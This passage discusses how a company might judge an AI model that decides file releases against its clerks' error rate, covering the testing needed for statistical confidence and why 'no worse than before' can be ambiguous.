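Suppose the company's clerks wrongly release one file in 100,000 requests. To show with 95% confidence that the model does no worse, the company would need to run 300,000 tests without a failure, which would cost about $6,000 in model charges. A model with the clerks' error rate would still make about 3,650 wrongful releases a year, as many as the clerks would have made. If the company accepts the clerks' record, it has little reason to demand a rate thousands of times lower before it uses the model.

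Even a requirement that a new system do no worse than the old one can be ambiguous, as Littlewood and Strigini noted. A new alarm may miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and operators may respond to it differently. The model might make fewer mistakes than the clerks but repeat the same one every time, which would help fraudsters who share their methods. The company would therefore have to compare harm from attacks as well as error rates on ordinary requests, and grade the clerks' decisions by the same rules as the model's.
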